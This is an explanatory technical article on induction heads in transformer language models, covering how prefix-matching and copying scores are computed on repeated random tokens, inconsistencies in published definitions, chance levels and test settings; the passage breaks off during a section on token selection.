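# Prefix-matching (induction) scores measured on repeated random tokens

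## Attention heads, induction, and why random tokens are used

An induction head is a small part of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If a passage contains the name "Privet Drive" and "Privet" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Drive" comes next. To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a block of random tokens twice in a row and record how strongly each head attends, at every repeated token, to the token that came next the first time. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which many papers call the induction score. The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behavior.

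### What an attention head does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

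Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A typical layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately, so the model can use earlier text only through the attention heads, which carry information from one position to another.

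An attention head first computes its attention pattern, a square table of weights. It computes a query vector and a key vector from the residual stream at each position. To fill in row t, it takes the dot product of the query at position t with the key at every position up to and including t, divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, and applies softmax, which makes the weights in the row positive and sum to 1. In symbols, A = softmax(QᵀK/√d). Rows correspond to query positions, where the head writes its output, and columns correspond to key positions, which it reads from. An entry of 0.9 in row 40, column 12 means that position 12 gets 90% of the weight in the head's output at position 40.

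To determine what it writes, the head computes a third vector, the value, at each position. It averages the values using the attention weights in the query position's row, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at that position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the part that sets the weights the query-key circuit and the part that sets the content the output-value circuit. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to save every attention pattern, then again with the saved patterns forced into place. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so one can study what each head writes separately from how it sets its attention weights. The prefix-matching score concerns only the query-key circuit.

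### Completing a pattern with two heads

Induction is usually written as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A occurs again. The rule holds for any A and B, so a model with an induction head can continue a pair that never appeared in its training data. This differs from having learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which is a fact about English.

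Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers produce this behavior in a two-layer model without MLPs. The first is a previous-token head, which attends to the token immediately before the query position and copies information about it forward. After it has run, the residual stream at each position holds the position's own token and also a mark recording the token before it. Take the sequence "violet anchor seven violet":

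| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet | none |
| 2 | anchor | violet |
| 3 | seven | anchor |
| 4 | violet | seven |

At position 4, the induction head, one layer up, builds its query from the current token, "violet". It builds its keys from the marks rather than the tokens themselves, so the best match is position 2, where the mark is "violet", and the head puts most of its attention there. Its output-value circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of "anchor". If no mark matches, the head attends to the special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

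The head therefore attends to "anchor" because of what came before it, and "anchor" itself has almost no effect on the match. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output.

In two-layer attention-only models, the two-head account of induction describes the previous-token head almost completely but leaves out a fair amount of what the induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. His group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact [A][B]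 … [A] matches recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens added another 10%.

The mechanism also varies. A diagram that Elhage and colleagues later corrected shows that two of the induction heads in their model also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism for the same behavior in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

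### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, no earlier head has recorded which token came before which, so nothing at "anchor" shows that "violet" preceded it. A first-layer head's attention score for a pair of positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copy. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and makes them more likely, whether or not they followed the current token before.

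Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the limit is not just a failure of training. The task is to output, for each token, whatever came right after its most recent earlier occurrence. For a one-layer transformer to solve it on inputs of length n, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and a precision that grows with log n, provided the vocabulary is no larger than n.

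The argument uses a one-layer transformer to send messages. Alice holds k bits, and Bob wants the one at an index only he knows. They interleave their inputs into a single sequence in which Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a zero before every other bit. The sequence ends in another question mark, so the correct final output is the bit Bob wants. With one layer, each head's output at that last position is a ratio of sums in which every term depends on a single position. Alice can therefore add up her own terms and send Bob the totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to hmp. No scheme lets Bob recover an arbitrary one of k bits from a message shorter than k bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to k. The argument fails for two layers because the second layer's keys at Alice's positions already contain information about Bob's input.

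The theorem concerns how model size must grow with input length, so a large enough one-layer model can still handle short inputs. In practice, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in their ordinary one-layer model. Longer matches do not seem to need much more depth, since *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction on a prefix of any fixed length.

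### Two definitions under one name

Elhage and colleagues introduced induction heads, defining them by mechanism as the later head in a two-head circuit. They checked for this mechanism in the model's weights. The matrix that compares the current token with the previous-token information written by the earlier head should favor identical tokens, and the matrix that writes the output should raise the logit of the attended token.

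Less than three months later, the same group published a study of models with MLPs and up to 13 billion parameters, whose weights are much harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence, which is a block of random tokens followed by exact copies of itself. On this sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Real heads do both to varying degrees, so the definition gives a scale rather than a yes or no.

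In small attention-only models, the definitions identify much the same heads, and Olsson and colleagues confirmed that the behavioral scores there correlate well with measures taken from the weights. No one has confirmed this for large models. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, rightly complains that readers switch between the meanings and conclude that the mechanism in large models is known. A head with the two-head mechanism will pass the behavioral test, but so would a head using GPT-2's alternative route, so passing does not show which mechanism a head uses.

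The prefix-matching score is narrower still, because it covers only one of the two behavioral properties. It averages entries in an attention pattern (the next section gives the formula) and does not measure what the head writes. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score, so by their definition these are not induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a probe built on prefix matching alone did worse than one that also used the head's output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a high score on both properties before it labels a head, but *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses only prefix matching.

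### Why the tokens are random

On ordinary text, an induction head and a plain copying head can be hard to tell apart. If a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" because it came after the earlier "Mrs". A copying head of the kind found in one-layer models may also attend to "Dursley", but because surnames tend to follow "Mrs", and it would have done so even if the earlier text had read "the Dursley family". Olsson and colleagues say they use random tokens for this reason. In a random sequence, no token is a plausible successor to any other, so a head that reliably finds the right position must be relying on the repetition.

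Their models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. If a block is drawn uniformly from that vocabulary, no model can predict the tokens of the first copy better than chance, so the average loss there is at least ln 65,536, or about 11.1 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). In the second copy, a model that exploits the repeat can bring the loss close to zero. Knowledge of English doesn't help in either copy. Elhage and colleagues had already run their two-layer model on random sequences repeated three times. They considered this probably the hardest test for an induction head, and theirs passed it.

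A drawback of repeated random tokens is that they don't resemble the training data. A high score shows that a head can do induction when the input has no other useful patterns, but the head may not do the same on ordinary prose.

### In-context learning and ablation

Induction heads attracted interest because Olsson and colleagues proposed them as the main source of in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of its input, without any change to its weights, and the term is used for two different measurements.

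The loss-difference score is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is close to the end of their 512-token samples. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 0.4, and a larger score means that the model gains more from context. Olsson and colleagues use both signs. Their formal definition subtracts the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, which would give −0.4 here, while their first argument about training uses the reverse order. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the positive version and call it "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from the other measurement.

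That other measurement is few-shot accuracy. The researcher gives the model only examples of a task, say ten English words with their French translations, followed by an eleventh English word, and counts how often the model completes it correctly. Yin and Steinhardt use ten examples per prompt and average over 19 tasks. Few-shot accuracy is what most people now mean by in-context learning. It need not change with the loss difference, because a model can lower its loss a great deal by using repeated names and phrases in a long document without getting any better at picking up a task.

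To test whether a head matters for either measure, researchers ablate it, removing its contribution while the model runs to see what changes. The simplest version, full ablation, replaces the head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream adjust. Olsson and colleagues mainly report a pattern-preserving version. They run the model once to save all attention patterns, then run it again with the head's output zeroed and the saved patterns forced on every head. This isolates the head's contribution to the content that later heads move, but misses any effect on where those heads attend. The test would therefore understate how much a previous-token head matters to induction, since that head's output contributes by changing the induction head's attention pattern.

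Yin and Steinhardt use mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts, because an output of all zeros can put the rest of the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. All of these methods measure the effect of removing a head while the others remain. If two heads do nearly the same job, removing either one may change very little.

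## How the score is computed

### Two copies

In the simplest version of the test, the researcher draws N random tokens, writes them out twice in a row and puts a start token in front (the special marker that opens a text). If the start token sits at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to N and the second copy fills positions N+1 to 2N. The i-th token of the block therefore occurs at position i and again at position N+i. At the later position, an induction head should attend to whatever followed the earlier occurrence, which is the token at position i+1. The prefix-matching score is the average of that one attention weight over the second copy:

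score = (1/N) × Σ A[N+i, i+1], summed over i = 1, …, N

A[q, k] stands for the entry in row q and column k of the head's attention pattern, the weight that query position q puts on key position k. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, so the score does too.

Suppose N = 4, the block is "violet anchor seven maple", and a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the correct positions.

| Query position | Token there | Target position | Token there | Weight on the target |
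|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | violet | 2 | anchor | 0.9 |
| 6 | anchor | 3 | seven | 0.8 |
| 7 | seven | 4 | maple | 0.7 |
| 8 | maple | 5 | violet | 0.6 |

The weights add up to 3.0, and the score is 3.0/4 = 0.75.

The last row is slightly odd because the token after the first "maple" is the "violet" that opens the second copy, so the target lies in the same copy as the query. Some researchers drop this row. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* averages over only the first N−1 tokens of the second copy, which here gives 2.4/3 = 0.8. The choice hardly matters at realistic lengths. That study averages over 40 sequences and uses blocks of 50 tokens, so a single row can move the result by at most 0.02.

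In a plot of the attention pattern, the entries that count toward the score form a diagonal line N−1 columns to the left of the main diagonal. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) call this line the "induction stripe" in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* and show it for a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. During the first copy of the tokens, when nothing has repeated yet, that head attends mostly to the start token. During the second copy, its attention weight moves to the stripe.

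The average hides how the weight varies from row to row. A head with 0.75 in every row gets the same score as a head with 1.0 in three of four rows and 0 in the fourth. Some unevenness comes from the test itself. Olsson and colleagues often found induction heads that match several preceding tokens. In the example, "violet" at position 5 comes after "maple", but at position 1 it came after the start token. A head that compares two tokens of context finds only half a match at position 5 and a full match from position 6 onward, so it may well lose some score on the first row even if it is good at induction.

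### Four copies and a missing sum

Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and write four copies in a row after a start token. They run the model on the resulting 101 tokens, record each head's attention pattern, and average the head's score over 10 such inputs.

With four copies, a token can have more than one earlier occurrence, and the two-copy formula doesn't specify which attention entries to use. Olsson and colleagues describe the score as "the average of all attention pattern entries" that lead from a token back to its targets in earlier repeats. If they mean a plain average, this definition cannot produce the numbers they report.

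Each token of the block has one target in the second of the four copies, because it has occurred once before. It has two targets in the third copy and three in the fourth, which makes six entries in the attention pattern. These entries lie in three rows, one for each copy after the first. The weights in a row sum to 1, so the six entries add up to at most 3, and their plain average cannot exceed 3/6 = 0.5. The same argument for C copies gives a ceiling of 2/C, which is 1 for two copies and falls with each copy added.

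Yet Olsson and colleagues list heads in their 13-billion-parameter model with scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) also uses four copies, of 50 tokens each, and describes the average in nearly the same words. It reports scores up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

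The numbers make sense if the weights on all earlier targets are first added up within each row, and only then averaged over rows. With C copies of N tokens:

score = 1/((C−1)N) × Σ over q of ( Σ over k in T(q) of A[q, k] )

Here q runs over every position from the second copy onward, and T(q) is the set of earlier positions whose preceding token matches the token at q. With two copies, T(q) has one member, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

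Suppose a head always puts 0.9 of its attention on correct targets and divides that weight evenly among them. For one token of the block, the weights are then 0.9 in the second copy, 0.45 on each of two targets in the third, and 0.3 on each of three in the fourth, for a total of 2.7. Summing within rows and averaging over the three rows gives the correct score of 0.9, while averaging over all six entries gives 0.45. A researcher who coded the published sentence literally would get half the correct score and might conclude that the model had no strong induction heads.

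Counting only the most recent earlier copy would also allow scores near 1, so the reported scores do not rule it out. But this rule conflicts with the phrase "all attention pattern entries", and it would give the head in the example only (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.3)/3 = 0.55, because the head attends to every earlier copy instead of just the latest. Elsewhere Olsson and colleagues describe the score as the average fraction of a head's attention weight that goes to the expected token, which is naturally a sum along a row.

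Ji-An and colleagues write the sum as an explicit formula. They build a target pattern, a table the same size as the attention pattern, with a 1 wherever the key position comes right after an earlier occurrence of the query's token and a 0 everywhere else. They multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the total attention. If the query's token has occurred several times before, the score adds together the attention in that row to the positions right after each occurrence.

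Ji-An and colleagues divide by the total attention over all rows, including those of the first copy, where a match is impossible because no token has occurred earlier. Their prompt is a start token and two copies of 100 words, so it has 201 rows, each summing to 1, and at most 100 of them can contribute to the numerator. The printed formula therefore has a maximum of 100/201, just under 0.5, although Ji-An and colleagues state that an ideal head scores 1. Their statement would hold if the sums covered only rows that have a match, or if they left out attention to the start token, where an induction head puts most of its attention during the first copy. Either is plausible. A score of 0.45 could therefore belong to a nearly perfect head or a middling one, depending on the divisor, which a reader cannot always infer from the text.

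### Before, on or after the earlier occurrence

The original definition is also inconsistent about which token the head should attend to. In the current text, Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching as attending back to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", but in the next sentence they write that the head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next", which is a different token.

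In the earlier example, "violet anchor seven maple violet anchor seven maple", suppose the query is the second "anchor", at position 6. Induction suggests "seven", at position 3, because it came after "anchor" the first time. Taken literally, however, the definition picks out "violet", at position 1, because that is the earlier token that "anchor" followed. A head that attended this way and copied the tokens would write the block backwards.

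Olsson and colleagues introduced the error in September 2022, when they revised the definition in two places. According to the change log, the definition had "incorrectly" referred to "tokens that were preceded by the current token". The original wording was right, since it describes "seven", which came right after "anchor", and the revision reversed its meaning. The recipe for the score now also refers to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", and a teaching page from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, repeats that sentence.

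Nobody seems to have built the score on the literal reading. Tom Lieberum applied the criterion to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in a comment published with the original work, and restated it as attending to the previous [B] when reading the last [A]. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses the same target. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* does too, saying that for a current token x_j with an earlier match x_i, the head should attend to x_{i+1}. Crosbie and Shutova describe the target as tokens that "directly followed" the same token in earlier repeats. The formulas in the speech-recognition study and in Ji-An and colleagues' work also use the position after the earlier occurrence.

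The definition in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is harder to reconcile with the rest. They tracked a two-layer attention-only model through training and credit their prefix-matching score to Olsson and colleagues, but they describe it as attention to the earlier copy of the same token. They generate 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence has a token [A] somewhere in the first half, a token [B] directly after it and a second [A] somewhere in the second half, and neither token appears anywhere else. The score is the attention weight that a head at the second [A] puts on the first [A], averaged over the sequences.

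The three versions are averages along neighboring diagonals of the attention pattern. For a query on the second occurrence of a token:

| Key position, relative to the earlier occurrence | Token in the example | Where this version appears |
|---|---|---|
| One before | violet | Corrected wording of Olsson and colleagues, read literally |
| The same position | anchor | Description by Hoogland and colleagues |
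| One after | seven | Standard score |

An ideal induction head scores 1 on the last row of the table and 0 on the others. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token is a different kind, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call a duplicate-token head. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". These heads also attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token in random sequences. Two induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John".

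The score Hoogland and colleagues describe would measure duplicate-token attention, but there is some reason to think they computed something else. They plant a [B] after the first [A] and keep it out of the rest of the sequence, which would be pointless if the score used only the attention weight on [A]. They also report that the score rises for the two second-layer heads that complete the induction circuit. The most likely explanation is that the text is off by one position and the code is right.

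The rising score doesn't settle the matter, because real induction heads don't focus perfectly on one position. Ji-An and colleagues averaged a head's raw (pre-softmax) attention scores at each distance from the earlier occurrence. For the GPT-2 small head with the highest matching score, these raw scores are higher within two positions of the earlier occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before it. A head that is learning induction could therefore gain some weight on the earlier [A] as a side effect, although softmax would shrink it relative to the weight on [B].

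The two designs differ in their sequences as well as their targets. In a repeated block, the tokens before the current one also match the tokens before its earlier occurrence. In the sequences of Hoogland and colleagues, only [A] recurs, and unrelated random tokens come before each of its two occurrences. A head that needs two matching tokens of context would score well on a repeated block and poorly on these sequences, even with the target set correctly. In Adam Scherlis's test, described above, induction heads in two-layer models made some use of longer matches, so the two designs may rank heads differently.

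### The copying score

To measure what a head writes, Olsson and colleagues use a separate test, also averaged over 10 examples. They draw 25 random tokens, again without the most and least common ones, but do not repeat them. They multiply the vector that the head adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses at the end to turn the residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on the logit of every token.

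Next they subtract the mean effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and only differences from the mean matter. They then set all negative values to zero (ReLU), which leaves only the tokens whose logits the head raises relative to the mean. Finally they compare how much the head raises the token it attends to with how much it raises all the tokens in the sample, and rescale the result to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token.

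Suppose a head attends entirely to "anchor" in a sample of four tokens, and after centering, its effects are +3 on "anchor", +1 on "seven", −2 on "violet" and −1 on "maple". The ReLU leaves 3, 1, 0 and 0. The attended token receives 3 of the 4 units of increase, a share of 0.75. Doubling this share and subtracting 1, so that scores range from −1 to 1, gives a copying score of 0.5.

This example treats the ratio as an ordinary share, which the published description does not quite support. Olsson and colleagues write that the ratio runs from 0 to 0.5 before rescaling, but an ordinary share would reach 1 for a head that raises only the attended token. Counting the attended token once more in the denominator gives the stated range. In the example, the ratio is then 3/(3+4), about 0.43, which rescales to 0.71. The two versions agree at the ends of the range but differ in the middle, sometimes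 even in sign. If the attended token receives 40% of the increase, the copying score is −0.2 with the ordinary share and about 0.14 with the other ratio. I would not read much into the sign of a copying score near zero.

The ReLU also removes information at the bottom of the scale. A head that lowers "anchor" by 3 and raises "seven" by 1 gets −1, and so does a head that leaves "anchor" unchanged and raises "seven" by 1. A strongly negative copying score therefore shows that the head does not promote what it attends to, but it is not enough to show that the head suppresses it.

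Two other features of the test can lower the score of heads that do copy in practice. The test follows only the direct path from the head to the logits, so a head will look weak if later layers must process its output first. Olsson and colleagues guess that this is why a translation head scores only 0.20. They also forgot to include the start token in this test, and they warn in a footnote that without it some heads that match prefixes on real data would get anomalously low scores.

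Other researchers use the name "copying score" for different quantities. Ji-An and colleagues, following Elhage and colleagues, compute theirs from the weights alone. They multiply the token embedding, the head's value and output matrices and the unembedding into one large matrix that shows how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. This matrix maps some combinations of tokens to multiples of themselves, and its eigenvalues λ are those multiples. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is copying. The score is Σλ/Σ|λ|, which ranges from −1 when all the eigenvalues are negative to 1 when all are positive. Olsson and colleagues used the same ratio to check their own copying score against the weights.

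Wang and colleagues instead compute a copy score, the percentage of 1,000 samples in which a head copies a name. They take the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP, pass it through the head's value and output matrices and the unembedding, and check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits. The heads that write the answer in their circuit score above 95%, while an average head scores below 20%. Because the score cannot be negative, Wang and colleagues detect heads that do the reverse of copying by flipping the sign of the product of the value and output matrices and running the same count again.

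### Heads that match prefixes and do not copy

The prefix-matching and copying scores agree for most heads. Olsson and colleagues found that a head with a positive prefix-matching score is more likely to have a positive copying score, and that this link is stronger among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The distribution of scores is sharper in their small models than in their large ones.

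The exceptions are the few prefix-matching heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues found in their models with more than 16 layers. There are two such models, one with 24 layers and 2.7 billion parameters and one with 40 layers and 13 billion. Olsson and colleagues call these heads "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and list them among the results they cannot explain.

Some heads in small models also lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. When Wang and colleagues ran their sign-flipped test on GPT-2 small, two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against a large loss when the model's best guess is wrong. They found the two heads in a task about names, not in a test of prefix matching, so these heads are not the same phenomenon. But they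 are evidence that a head can attend to the token the model is about to predict and push against that prediction, and no attention score can distinguish such a head from one that helps.

Crosbie and Shutova use only prefix matching to identify induction heads. Citing work by Bansal and colleagues on OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, they argue that high prefix-matching scores specifically indicate induction heads, while less relevant heads also tend to copy well. In a footnote, they say that the score is a proxy that identifies "behavioural" induction heads, and that confirming a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

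Their argument shows that copying alone is a poor filter for induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had found that most heads in a one-layer model copy, even though such a model has no induction heads, so a list of the best copiers would include many heads that do something else. Prefix matching is much more selective. But their argument doesn't show that every head that passes the prefix-matching test also copies, and anti-copying heads pass it without copying.

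How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Crosbie and Shutova take the top 1% and the top 3% of heads, which in Llama-3-8B means roughly 10 and 31 heads. If the list contained two or three anti-copying heads, removing the whole list would remove both heads that make the repeated token more likely and heads that make it less likely, and the measured effect would probably understate what the ordinary induction heads do. The study did not report copying scores, so the number of anti-copying heads in that model is unknown.

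The extra check takes little compute. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on repeated random tokens for their two induction heads, and each head passed both. When Lieberum searched GPT-2 and GPT-Neo for heads with both properties, he found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

### A check against the weights

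Both scores measure behavior on a particular kind of input. Olsson and colleagues also looked for prefix matching in the weights, an analysis that doesn't depend on the choice of test sequence.

The calculation starts from the step in the two-head mechanism where the induction head compares the current token with the marks left by a previous-token head. This comparison has its own matrix, W, with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "violet" and column "anchor" is the amount by which the induction head's raw attention score rises when the current token is "violet" and the mark at the key position is "anchor". A head that matches prefixes should have its large entries on the diagonal, where the current token and the mark are the same.

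To compute this, Olsson and colleagues first measure how closely each head in an earlier layer resembles a previous-token head, by averaging its attention from each token to the one immediately before it on a sample of text. They then multiply out W for each pairing of the induction candidate with an earlier head, and add these matrices together, weighting each by its earlier head's previous-token score. Finally, they take the trace of the total, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues. A large positive trace means the candidate tends to raise its attention to positions that come after a copy of the current token.

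This trace agrees with the prefix-matching score in small attention-only models. The agreement is useful evidence because the two numbers come from entirely different procedures. The prefix-matching score is measured by running the model on random tokens and requires no theory of how the head works. The trace relies on such a theory and requires running the model only to get the previous-token scores.

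The trace is still a crude summary. Softmax compares the entries within a row, so adding the same constant to a whole row changes the trace but not the attention weights. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, a matrix with 4 in every cell and a matrix with 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere both have a trace of 12, but the first gives no preference to matching tokens and the second gives a strong one. The good correlation suggests that this is not a serious problem in the small models, but a large trace in a single head is weaker evidence of matching than it seems.

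The trace also covers only one path through the model. The full calculation of a head's attention scores has many terms, one for each path, and deeper models have more of them. Olsson and colleagues picked the simplest term that could produce prefix matching, in which the query comes straight from the token embedding and the key comes through a single previous-token head. A head that matches on two or three preceding tokens needs other terms, which the trace doesn't measure. The measure is undefined in the first layer, which has no earlier heads. In models with MLPs, tokens can also influence attention scores through nonlinear steps that no such matrix captures, so the comparison is limited to attention-only models.

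Olsson and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 has a position-based mechanism, which the trace does not measure. In Ji-An and colleagues' account, the earlier head is a duplicate-token head that passes on the position embedding of the earlier copy, a vector that encodes that token's position in the text. This changes the induction head's queries, whereas the trace measures an effect on its keys. The mechanism never compares the current token with information about the preceding token, so a head could have a prefix-matching score close to 1 and a trace close to zero.

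Unlike GPT-2, the small models do not add position information to the residual stream, so the position-based mechanism could not occur in them. The trace was validated only on these models, so the validation could not have revealed that the trace misses this mechanism.

The mechanism in GPT-2 is less clear than the contrast suggests. Wang and colleagues replaced the signals that reach the keys of the two induction heads in their GPT-2 small circuit with signals from sentences containing other names. They found two earlier heads whose contribution mattered, both previous-token heads, as the two-head mechanism predicts. At least part of the induction in GPT-2 small therefore works through the keys. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check the heads' weights as Elhage and colleagues had, and their experiment does not rule out that positions also contribute through the queries of the same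 heads.

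## Test settings, chance levels and cut-offs

### What a head scores by accident

A head that plays no part in induction still puts some weight on the correct positions, and the amount depends on the length of the test sequence. The simplest reference point is a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position it can attend to. With a start token at position 0, a head at position q can attend to q+1 positions, including its own, and gives each a weight of 1/(q+1). In a test with two copies of a 50-token block, the scored rows are positions 51 to 100, so the weight on the target falls from 1/52 to 1/101 and averages about 0.014.

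For a block of N tokens, the calculation is:

even-attention score = (1/N) × (1/(N+2) + … + 1/(2N+1)) ≈ 0.69/N

The approximation works because the reciprocals of the whole numbers from N to 2N add up to roughly ln 2, or 0.69, whatever N is. Doubling the block length therefore halves the chance level, which is 0.027 for a block of 25 tokens and 0.0007 for a block of 1,000. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) puts chance for a random head at about 0.011, which is what uniform attention gives for a block of about 60 tokens.

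More copies raise the chance level a little if the score adds up each query's weights on all its earlier targets. A query in the fourth copy has three targets, so even attention puts three times as much weight on targets as it would if there were only one. The chance level is 0.031 for four copies of 25 tokens, the setting Olsson and colleagues used, and 0.016 for four copies of 50.

Heads that do no induction rarely attend evenly, so they can score above or below the chance level, which assumes even attention. With 50-token blocks, the target lies 49 positions back, so a previous-token head, which attends one position back, scores close to 0. A head that always attended exactly 49 positions back would score 1 without matching any tokens. Repeating the test with a different block length would reveal this, because the target would move and the head's score would fall sharply.

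### Block length, copies and the start token

Some induction heads need a few repeated tokens before they respond. Penzai's tutorial *Induction Heads in Gemma 2B* (2024) uses the Penzai software library to search an open-weight model for induction heads. Most of the candidate heads start attending to the target only one or two tokens into the second copy. Missing two rows lowers a head's score by 0.1 on the tutorial's 20-token block, 0.04 on a block of 50 and 0.002 on a block of 1,000. Adding copies also shrinks this loss if the head keeps following the repeat from one copy to the next. With four copies of 25 tokens, the head misses 2 rows out of 75, which lowers its score by about 0.03.

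A longer block also makes the matching token harder to find. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a longer context increases the distance between query and key and adds distracting positions. A score of 0.5 on a 1,000-token block is therefore probably more impressive than the same score on a 25-token block.

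*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used the longest blocks, 1,000 common tokens written out twice, and reported puzzlingly high scores for eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mean scores across all heads range from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B, hundreds of times the even-attention level of 0.0007. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which would mean that nearly every head puts at least a fifth of its attention on one position out of more than a thousand.

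That is hard to believe. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more. A language model also needs heads that do other things, such as previous-token heads, which should score close to zero here. Bajaj and colleagues print the standard formula for two copies and specify weights taken after the softmax, so the formula does not explain the gap, but a rescaling step that they do not describe could. The order of the heads may still be right, but these values are not safe to compare with scores from elsewhere.

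The start token matters because an induction head attends to it when nothing has repeated, as the candidate heads in Gemma do. Without it, an ordinary token sits in the first position, and the input may differ from those in the model's training. This fits Olsson and colleagues' warning that some prefix-matching heads score anomalously low without a start token. Dropping the token changes the chance level, the score from even attention, by only about 0.0002 for a 50-token block.

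### Which tokens go into the block

A block drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary will include tokens that hardly ever occurred in training. Training has barely adjusted the vectors for these tokens, so a head may have little to match on. Crosbie and Shutova therefore leave out the most common 4% and least common 4% of tokens. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) do the same in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, and also make all 50 tokens in the block different.

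Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that a token's rarity affects copying. They gave each model ten random tokens followed by a target token, then ten unrelated random tokens, then the first ten again, and checked whether it predicted the target. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers used a token's number in the vocabulary as a stand-in for its frequency, because the tokenizer builds common tokens first and gives them low numbers.

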